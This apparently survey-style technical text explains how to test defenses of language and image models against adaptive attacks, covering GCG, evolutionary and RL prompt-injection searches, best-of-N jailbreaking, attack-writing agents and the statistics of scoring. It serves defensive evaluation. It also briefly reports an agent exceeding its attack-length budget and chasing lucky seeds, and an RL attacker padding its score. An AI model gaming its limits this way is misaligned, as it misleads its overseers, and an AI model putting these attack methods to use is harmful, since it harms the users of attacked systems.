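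Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, adds a string of tokens to the request and changes them to lower a loss. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer in a chosen way. At each step, GCG uses the gradient only to select a batch of promising one-token replacements, then runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

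Nasr and colleagues give the usual budget as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries per attack, for a string of only 20 tokens. If the defense runs ten copies of every prompt, as some versions of SmoothLLM do, the same attack needs 2.56 million model runs. At ten runs per second, it would take about three days instead of seven hours.

The factor of ten applies only if the attacker runs all ten copies for every candidate. They could instead test each of the 512 candidates on two random copies and then run all ten copies for the best 16. This takes 1,184 model runs per step, or 592,000 in total, which is 2.3 times the original number. The scores from two copies are noisier, so the attack might need more steps.

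Other attacks on language models don't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues describe both these attacks and GCG as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the search.

In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is a language model. It reads the part of the defense's paper that explains the method, writes a candidate attack, sees the defended system's answer and a score, and tries again, up to five times. After 32 such sessions on a target, training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that scored better than the others.

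Their evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts. A language model is given some of these with their results and writes eight new variants, which the program runs against the target. A second model rates each outcome from 1 to 10, because a record of success or failure would not show which failed attempts came close. The program keeps the best attempt for each range of length and diversity, which stops variants of one idea from filling the pool. The limit was 800 queries per scenario.

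People also run the same loop by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote prompt injections for AI agents, watched each agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their injections.

The evolutionary search was limited to 800 queries, compared with GCG's 256,000, but each of the 800 ran a whole agent, and the search also used compute for the two language models that wrote and rated the attempts.

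### Results on twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses. Three add text to the prompt, three retrain the model to resist attacks, four are filters that flag suspicious text, and two, including MELON, rely on a secret. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, which is how they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

For example, Spotlighting marks trusted text so that the model can distinguish it from text written by outsiders. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did better than most defenses, with an attack success rate of 71%. Nasr and colleagues tried GCG on only one defense. It succeeded 96% of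 the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning, so gradient attacks on text can work even if they are unreliable.

Most of these 12 defenses were not stochastic preprocessors. None votes over randomly altered copies of a prompt or purifies images. The results are strong evidence that developers tested their defenses too weakly, but give little indication of how well a randomized defense would do. Randomness would make the scores noisier, so the search would probably need several queries to rate each candidate.

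Some defenses survive stronger attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests five prompt injection defenses that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Automated adaptive attacks succeeded against four of them but not against Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls. Other defenses make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. These suit only some tasks, but Nasr and colleagues left them out because their attack would have been certain to fail in most scenarios.

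Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with the human contestants on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded on 69%, and at least one person succeeded on every scenario. This comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each scenario and a single success was enough, while the search had one run with no restarts. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

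The contestants could refine their attacks through repeated interaction with the target, but they did not know which defenses might be present. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls such attackers "iterative-adaptive" and distinguishes them from "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know how the defense works. The contestants still broke every defense. Giving them the defense's design would have made the test more demanding.

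Automated attackers have since matched or outperformed people on at least one test of this kind. Wallace and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when limited to a single attack that it could not try out first. GPT-Red, which could query the target, did much better than the people. However, the scenarios were supplied, and Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may come up with scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not.

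### Plotting success against effort

Let $S_a(n)$ be the share of targets that attack $a$ has broken after $n$ units of effort. If the tester saves every success, this curve never falls. Each step on the effort axis should double the effort, because the tenth hour of an attack usually adds much less than the first. For images, testers often plot robust accuracy instead, which falls as the attack breaks more targets.

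Räber and colleagues' results for CRDR at its high-realism setting show why the same number of steps doesn't suit every test. The table gives its accuracy on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.1% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

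At 2/255, the curve is flat from about 100 steps, with later differences of about 20 images or fewer. At 8/255, accuracy is still falling at the end. The last doubling lowered it by one percentage point, about an eighth of the accuracy that remained. A tester with this budget should run the attack longer, or at least report that accuracy had not leveled off.

A plateau means that more of the same effort with the same attack is unlikely to help. It doesn't show that the defense is robust, because the attacker can choose the best attack available:

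$$\mathrm{ASR}^*(n) = \max_a S_a(n) \ge S_a(n)$$

The Hyperprior compressor has the flattest curve in Räber and colleagues' study, and its own gradient is useless to an attacker. However, an attack using a trained stand-in for the compressor broke it almost completely.

Attacks on text level off in the same misleading way. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke every scenario it had missed. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on ten tasks that required tricking an agent into leaking data, and plotted successes against the tokens each attacker had used. Both did about equally well on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones, so a tester with only GPT-5.5 could have mistaken its plateau for the limit of what an attacker could achieve.

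A curve can also be flat at the start. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defenses, flags an input if a model that reads it fails to repeat a secret key. The reinforcement learning attack scored almost nothing against it early in training. Partway through, the attacker found a few examples that partly worked and quickly refined them into a full break. Stopping after the first flat stretch would have made Data Sentinel look secure.

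With few targets, a plateau may be just noise. The search's 69% on 29 scenarios has a standard error of about nine points. Suppose that the tester doubled the budget and broke none of the nine remaining scenarios. The 95% confidence bound on the success rate of such an extension would still be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 28\%.$$

For a randomized defense, accuracy also varies from one step to the next. In the attack on the shortened diffusion purifier, it averaged 28.1% between steps 50 and 100, with a low of 21.9%. Each of the 64 images accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the low was probably partly due to chance. The average is a fairer estimate of the accuracy on a single run.

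How an attack uses its queries affects how its success rate grows with the query budget. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacker learned from each result. The sequential attempts succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and the gap widened as the budget increased. Nasr and colleagues, whose search was already sequential, expect that running several searches in parallel would help it get past its plateau. A good budget therefore allows both long runs and several fresh starts.

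A reasonable rule is to stop an attack once two consecutive doublings of the compute budget have added no more successes than noise could explain, and then to try an attack that works differently. This could be PGD with a different gradient for an image defense, or an evolutionary search followed by human attackers for a prompt defense. Testers should also check that the plotted successes are real. One reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo the phrase but revealed little about the defense.

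### Does slowing an attack count as robustness?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that much of real-world security depends on computations that nobody can feasibly carry out. But they don't think a defense is secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Räber and colleagues likewise argue that a defense isn't robust just because its gradients take a lot of computation.

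Adding ten bits to a cryptographic key makes a brute-force attack 1,024 times as long and adds almost no computation for the defender. Running ten copies of each prompt makes an attack at most ten times as long, which is like adding 3.3 bits, and it also multiplies the defender's computation for every ordinary prompt by ten. Attackers can often reduce the extra computation they need, as the two-copy shortcut for GCG shows, but the defender must run all ten copies every time.

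The case for counting an attack's queries and compute is that real attackers have limited money and patience, and a company can block accounts that send too many suspicious requests. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers, and their data support this. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, the search succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries before its first success. With PIGuard, the median was 46, and in 29% of scenarios the search never succeeded within 800 queries. That is a real obstacle for an attacker whose account is blocked after 20 queries. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

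The compute needed to attack the diffusion purifier is a much bigger problem for testers than for attackers, because testers need many images to estimate a success rate. Räber and colleagues needed two A100 GPUs for two days to attack 64 images, or about 16 images per GPU-day, with only nine diffusion steps. At this rate, 1,000 images would take 62.5 GPU-days, and the 50,000 images they used for most of the compressors would take one GPU more than eight years. An attacker who wants a single image misclassified needs about 1.5 GPU-hours, or roughly $3 at $2 per GPU-hour.

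Attackers can also develop most of an attack where the defender can't see or limit it. In one case, an AI agent ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red tested many messages in a simulation of that business, then attacked the real agent and got it to cut an item's price to $0.50. A limit on live queries makes practicing in a simulation more important but doesn't prevent it.

A defense claim can therefore include how much of a resource an attack needs if the defender limits the attacker's access to that resource, as Clearpane's maker does with live queries. GPU-hours don't qualify, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the number an attack needs. A tester who runs out of compute should report how much they used and whether the attack's success rate was still rising.

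### AI agents that write attacks

Developers often describe the effort behind a test in human hours, such as a week of work by two experts. This made sense when people had to think up, program and run every attack, but AI agents can now do part of that work.

In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues counted an image defense as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. In the first version of the study, attacking one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. In the final version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses on its own. A group of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a set that experts had rewritten as exercises with clean, simple code.

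Agents do worse on real code than on exercises, so an agent's failure to break a defense is weak evidence that the defense works. No model in the first version could attack any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that release didn't have. Agents also sometimes rewrote a randomized defense correctly and then rejected their own work because its outputs didn't exactly match the original's. Fixing the random seed during this check would avoid the problem. People struggle with research code too. Carlini and colleagues could not get most of the published defenses they considered to run, even after a few hours of manual work.

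In *Claudini*, agents write new search algorithms instead of attacking one defense at a time. An agent starts with 33 published methods, most of them related to GCG, then programs a variant, tests it with a fixed compute budget and uses the result to plan the next one. One target was a model that screens requests for safety. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 harmful requests past it. With the same compute budget per attack, an algorithm that Claude Opus 4.6 developed over 100 rounds got 80% past it, and a second, independent run reached 75%. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, agents' algorithms reached a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

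The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse when they started with GCG alone. Even so, their results show that, at a fixed compute budget, an attack can plateau because of its algorithm. *Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least withstand such agents. This is reasonable when the tester has the model's weights, but the experiments didn't include a defense that randomly alters its input. How well agents handle noisy scores in a text attack is still unknown.

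The tester needs to supervise an agent's budget. When one of the *Claudini* agents ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the attack string beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss on the request used for development but did not help on new ones. The tester should enforce the limits with code that the agent can't change, and measure success on targets that the agent has never seen.

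A developer can also overestimate a model's robustness by testing it with an attacker whose attacks it was trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate against it in the prompt injection exercise was then below 4%. The scenarios in that exercise were new to GPT-5.6, but a different attacker might still succeed more often.

None of these studies measured how many hours an expert would have needed for the same results, so they can't be used to convert agent runs into expert hours. But a person can now start an agent and leave it to run hundreds of experiments, so the hours they work no longer limit how many attacks they can try. "Forty hours of expert testing" could now mean forty hours spent typing prompts or directing a team of agents.

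Testers who use agents should therefore name the model and report the tokens and compute it used, the number of experiments, and the published attacks it started with. They can also measure effort in cycles, as in *AutoRISE* (2026), where a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak program. Each cycle of editing and testing gets a fixed amount of time, so the tester can plot success against the number of cycles. Hours of human work are still worth reporting. Testers should also repeat the test when a stronger model comes out, since an earlier agent may have failed to break the defense because its programming skills were limited.

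## Counting repeated attempts and scoring success

Once an attack has produced an image or a prompt, the tester needs to know whether it beats the defense. If the defense is randomized, one run is not enough to tell, because it tests only one random draw and the attacker can usually submit the same input again.

### The Nag Factor

Lucas and colleagues call this problem the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The researchers assume an attacker who has stopped optimizing, resubmits one input, and sees only the returned label.

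Suppose that the defended model classifies the input correctly with probability $p$ on each run, and that the runs are independent. It is right on the first two runs with probability $p \times p$, and on all of the first $N$ with probability

$$p^N.$$

If a randomized defense classifies an input correctly with probability $p = 0.95$ on each independent run, the chance that every run is correct is about 60% for ten runs and 0.6% for a hundred. A tester who ran this input once would most likely record it as robust, but an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly get an error.

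With a fixed seed, the model is either always right or always wrong on a given input, so repeating the input changes nothing. If the defender picks the seed at random and then keeps it, the chance that the model is correct on all of a hundred attempts is still 95%, the same as on the first attempt. Lucas and colleagues compared the two versions of randomized smoothing on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The version with fresh noise became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies, as in the original defense.

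A fixed seed stops only exact repeats. The attacker can still change a pixel and try again.

Wang, Fu and colleagues point out in *DiffHammer* that a single run is adequate only for inputs that always or never fool the defense, and that many inputs to diffusion purifiers fool it only on some runs. If an image fools the defense on 20% of runs, a one-run test records it as safe 80% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

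Testing with more runs need not add much computation, because an EOT attack already runs the defense several times at every step. Wang and colleagues use the results of those runs to estimate how often the current image succeeds. The tester should still score the final image on fresh runs, because an image chosen for fooling the defense on ten particular draws may have done so partly by luck.

### Four scores from one set of runs

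A tester can summarize repeated runs in at least four ways. The single-run score is the share of inputs that the model gets right on one run. The average score is the share of correct results over all inputs and runs. Worst-case robustness over $N$ is the share of inputs that the model gets right on all $N$ runs. The majority-vote score is the share of inputs for which the most common result is correct.

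The table shows five attacked images, each run five times through a defended classifier.

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 3 |
| D | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 |
| E | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 |

Suppose that the wrong answers for each image all give the same wrong label. The scores are then:

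| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single run, using run 1 | 4 of 5 images | 80% |
| Average | 13 of 25 results | 52% |
| Majority vote | A, B and C | 60% |
| Worst case over 5 | A only | 20% |

All four figures describe the same defense under the same attack. A tester who had used only run 2 would have reported a single-run score of 40%. The single-run and average scores both estimate the chance that the defense resists one submission, but the average is less noisy. The worst-case score is the share of images that survive all $N$ runs, so it can't be interpreted without $N$. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers fell below 30% robustness when an image had to survive ten runs.

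The right score depends on how the product produces an answer and how many times an attacker can try. If the product runs the model once per submission and allows 50 submissions, the tester needs the worst result of the 50. If it takes a vote over several runs before answering, each column of the table should hold the outcome of one whole vote, because that is what each submission produces.

A few correct classifications are weak evidence that a particular image won't fool the model. An image that the model classifies correctly ten times out of ten could still fool it on up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. Reducing that bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without an error.

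### Voting and resubmission

Majority voting helps when the defense resists on most runs. Suppose that an attacked prompt gets past it on 30% of runs, and that the system takes ten runs and gives a harmful answer only if at least six of them fail. The chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} = 4.7\%.$$

The vote has cut the failure rate from 30% to less than 5%. But the attacker can submit the prompt again, and the system will take a new vote with new random draws. The chance that at least one of 20 votes fails is

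$$1-(1-0.047)^{20} \approx 62\%.$$

Without voting, at least one of 20 submissions would succeed 99.9% of the time, so voting does slow this attacker down. Running more copies would slow the attacker further. If the system ran 100 copies and an attack succeeded only when at least 51 of them failed, each submission would succeed less than once in 10,000 times.

An adaptive attacker would respond by making each run more likely to fail. Once most runs fail, voting helps the attacker. If the prompt gets past 70% of runs, a vote of ten fails 85% of the time. Against a system that votes, the attacker should therefore try to make as many inputs as possible succeed on more than half of runs, and an attack that succeeds on 30% of runs may be close to doing so.

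### Best-of-N attacks on language models

Language models are usually random even without a defense, because they sample each word from a set of likely ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this randomness. A program makes random surface changes to a forbidden request, such as altering its capital letters, and sends each version to the model until a judge flags a harmful answer or the program reaches $N$ attempts. The attack needs no gradients and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones.

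Hughes and colleagues tested 2024 models on 159 harmful requests. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single attempt with the unaltered request worked on Sonnet only 0.6% of the time. Yet when they resent prompts that had succeeded, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time. A developer who tries once to reproduce a reported jailbreak will therefore usually see a refusal and could wrongly conclude that the report was mistaken.

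An attempt against a randomized prompt defense can involve up to four random steps: the attacker's changes, the defense's changes, the model's sampling and the judge's verdict. The tester should repeat every step that would vary in a real attack. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that evaluations often treat sampling as an afterthought, and recommends counting it in the attack's budget.

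Two success rates are comparable only if the attacks were allowed the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens a mismatch to judging two treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on GPT-4.1-mini in which random text changes did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attack strings, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

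### Why the average success rate is not enough

If $\bar\theta$ is the average success rate of one attempt, $N$ attempts will succeed on a share $1-(1-\bar\theta)^N$ of requests only if every request is equally hard. Suppose that an attack has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average is about 10%, so the formula gives a success rate of more than 99.9% after 100 attempts. But the attack will have broken almost all of the easier requests and only 9.5% of the harder ones, or 55% overall.

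The correct formula applies the power to each request's own success probability $\theta_i$ and then averages:

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of requests, and ASR@N is the share for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. The same applies to images. If every image has a 95% chance of surviving each run, almost none will survive all of 100 runs. If 95% of images always survive and the rest never do, the worst-case score stays at 95%.

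*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defenses on the model Gemma-2-9B: SAGE, which tells the model to assess each request before answering it, and a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Raising these averages to the hundredth power would predict that 100 attempts break 18% of requests under SAGE and 99% under the classifier, but the measured figures were 12% and 10%.

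The classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests. It always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, and this attack sent one fixed prompt per request, so repeating a blocked prompt never got it through. SAGE's few failures were spread across more requests, so repeating the attack increased the number of requests on which it succeeded at least once.

### The exact estimator

If the tester can afford at least $N$ attempts per request, no model of the difficulty is necessary. Suppose that the tester makes $M$ attempts on a request, stores every result and finds $k$ successes. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to choose $N$ of those attempts, and in $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of them every chosen attempt failed. The chance that a random set of $N$ contains at least one success is therefore

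$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

If fewer than $N$ attempts failed, the result is 1. The tester calculates this for each request and averages the results. For example, with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives 19% for $N = 10$ and 75% for $N = 50$. Using the observed 2% success rate directly, as $1-(1-0.02)^{50}$, would give 64% for $N = 50$.

The formula also gives the worst-case robustness of a randomized classifier over any number of runs up to the number stored. If an image is classified correctly in $c$ of $M$ runs, the probability that it is classified correctly in every run of a random subset of $N$ is $\binom{c}{N}/\binom{M}{N}$. For the five images in the earlier table, average robustness is 52%, and worst-case robustness is 38% over two runs and 20% over five.

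To use this estimator, the tester has to keep making attempts after the first success, since otherwise $k$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts on every request and also reported the expected number of attempts needed for the first success, which is $(M+1)/(k+1)$. With 2 successes in 100, that is about 34. This number is useful to a company that blocks accounts after a set number of suspicious requests.

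The estimator only works for up to $M$ queries. Clearpane's claim allows 500 queries per request. If each query has a 0.2% chance of success, an attack would succeed within 500 queries 63% of the time, but a test with 20 queries would find a success only 4% of the time. Testing the claim directly therefore requires all 500 queries per request.

### Predicting larger numbers of attempts

Feng and colleagues propose a way to estimate the risk from fewer attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For each request, the number of successes in $n$ attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. For large $N$, the share of requests that the attack has not broken is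 approximately

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Dividing this expression for $N$ by the same expression for $n$ removes the gamma functions and gives the version that Feng and colleagues found most accurate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

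For example, if an attack breaks 60% of requests in 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 84%. With a larger $\alpha$, the share of unbroken requests falls faster as attempts increase.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the method used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which calculates $1-(1-k/n)^N$ for each request and averages the results, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed, whereas the beta distribution allows for requests that succeed too rarely to have done so yet.

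The method may not work over longer ranges. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked two small Qwen models with up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, whereas under the beta model $\alpha$ would settle at a fixed value as $N$ grew. Biroli instead models the logarithm of the success probability as approximately normally distributed. When this model was fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, its predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 on one Qwen model and 2 on the other for the beta model.

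Most of these experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. Biroli found the same general pattern with character changes, though. The beta method did well over the tenfold range that Feng and colleagues tested, and on the smaller Qwen model the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Predictions far beyond the tested range need a direct test on at least some requests.

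The number of requests sets another limit. After enough attempts, only the hardest request remains unbroken, and the rest of the curve describes that one request. Biroli shows that this makes the unbroken share suddenly start falling much faster, which other researchers had interpreted as a change in how the attack scales. With more requests, the faster fall starts at a larger $N$.

### Sampling temperature

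A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely one. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) raised the attacked model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found that the attack success rate changed by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Temperature may matter more when an attacker repeats the attempt, even though this result seems to suggest that testers can ignore it.

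Chouldechova and colleagues measured the success rate of each of 100 prompts separately. The average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates varied much more between prompts as the temperature rose. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 gains nothing because the result should be the same each time, but at a higher temperature, a prompt that failed the first time may still work one time in twenty.

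Some defenses add to this effect. SAGE has the model assess the request and answer it in the same response, so each new attempt also gets a new safety decision. SelfDefend instead has a separate model assess the request, always at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues attacked both defenses with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. The table shows how many requests the attack succeeded on.

| Model | Defense | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
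|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 96 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE | 59 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SelfDefend | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 97 | 74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAGE | 12 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SelfDefend | 21 | 17 |

Turning off sampling reduced the attack's success against SAGE far more than against the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defense should not combine screening and answering in one response. Changing the temperature also changes which answers the model tends to give, so the drop in success may not be due to sampling alone.

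Testing SAGE only at temperature 0 would have missed most of these failures. The test should use the temperature of the deployed product, or the highest one the attacker can set.

### Attempts that are not really different

The estimates above assume that every attempt gives the attacker a new chance. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks broke this assumption, because it always produced the same prompt for a given request and they had set the model to temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The hundred attempts on each request were really one attempt repeated, with tiny differences caused by how the computer grouped its calculations. Reading the stored answers would not have revealed the problem, because every answer was genuine. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

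They now recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and reporting the median. Their main tests scored 0.97 to 1.00 after the repair. A low score needs an explanation but doesn't always indicate an error, because a defense that blocks a request may return the same standard refusal every time.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee that a hosted model will give identical answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at this setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5%. However, small differences in wording don't show that repeated attempts are independent.

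### The same attacks under different judges

A classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but deciding whether a jailbreak worked takes a judge, and the choice of judge can change the result completely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, checks whether a response refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. The table shows results for three of the attacks, averaged over the models, and for a separate test on Llama 2 that sent each request 100 times without any attack.

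| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack, 100 answers per request | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These contained no refusal, so keyword matching counted them as successes.

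The Qwen3 judge gave higher scores than the classifier to both the fictional scenarios and the persuasive rewording, so it isn't simply the strictest of the three. Its 2.7% may not be the true rate, since Nguyen and colleagues had not checked this judge against human labels. The classifier also received only one response per request, selected by another program, so some of the differences come from that selection.

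The last row supports the argument about repetition. None of the unaltered requests succeeded against Llama 2 on the first answer, according to any judge. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests succeeded according to the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% did according to one researcher's informal reading.

### False positives accumulate

A judge that makes occasional mistakes has its own Nag Factor. If it wrongly flags a harmless response with probability $f$, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

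$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a false-positive rate of 1%. After 50 attempts per request, it would report a success on 39.5% of requests even if the model had refused every time.

False positives also outnumber real successes when real successes are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 11 of every 12 flags are then false. A judge with 99% accuracy on a balanced set of examples can therefore be nearly useless for scoring a best-of-N attack.

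Human audits confirm this. Biroli had people read 500 responses without knowing how the judges had scored them. Only 14% of the responses flagged by one common judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged, and the labelers rated only 22% of them as harmful. In one comparison of attacks, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

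Schwinn and colleagues conclude that four other judges did little better than chance on these responses. These were difficult cases because the first judge had already filtered out the responses it labeled safe, including most plain refusals. Accuracy on all responses would be much higher, but accuracy on the flagged responses matters more here because they determine the ASR.

Combining several judges helps only partly. In Biroli's audit, 88% of responses flagged by both judges were harmful. But Schwinn and colleagues found requests where their judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement between judges can't replace human labels.

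### Validating a judge

The tester first has to write down what counts as a success, because the success rate can depend heavily on the definition. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the attack got some harmful content for 67 of 100 requests, but specific, usable details for only 24. Both figures can be useful if the tester states which one a claim refers to.

People should then label a sample of responses from the experiment itself, without knowing which attack or defense produced them or what the judge decided. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged responses from every attack. A judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail on garbled text or translations, and a defense that alters prompts can produce more of both. Zhang and colleagues validated their judge on 100 labeled responses but acknowledge that none came from a best-of-N attack.

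The labels give the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). If a share $a$ of all responses is harmful, the share that the judge flags is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

The tester can solve this equation for $a$, but the answer is unreliable when $a$ is close to zero or when the error rates were measured on a different kind of response. The answer is also the share of responses that are harmful, not the share of requests with at least one harmful response. To estimate the share of requests, the tester has to check the judge over the full number of attempts. A simple control is to give the judge $N$ responses per request that people know to be harmless and count how many requests it marks as broken.

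Schwinn and colleagues correct the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This can lower the ASR too much when a request has several flagged responses, because only one has to be a real success. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of containing a real success, and a request with five has a 71% chance. Errors are often not independent, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may misclassify the next for the same reason. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

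Stopping an attack at the first response flagged as successful can also hide real successes. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response and reclassified the false positives as failures, but their attack had already stopped on those requests. They note that this produced misleading plateaus in some models' success rates. The attack should resume after a false positive, and the earlier attempts should still count toward $N$.

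The judge's verdict should not be random. Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row to count a success. For one attack, the ASR was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. A response that gets a harmful verdict 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row. Across their tests, accepting a single harmful verdict gave an ASR 12 to 24 points higher than requiring ten. Some of these tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move the result by ten points.

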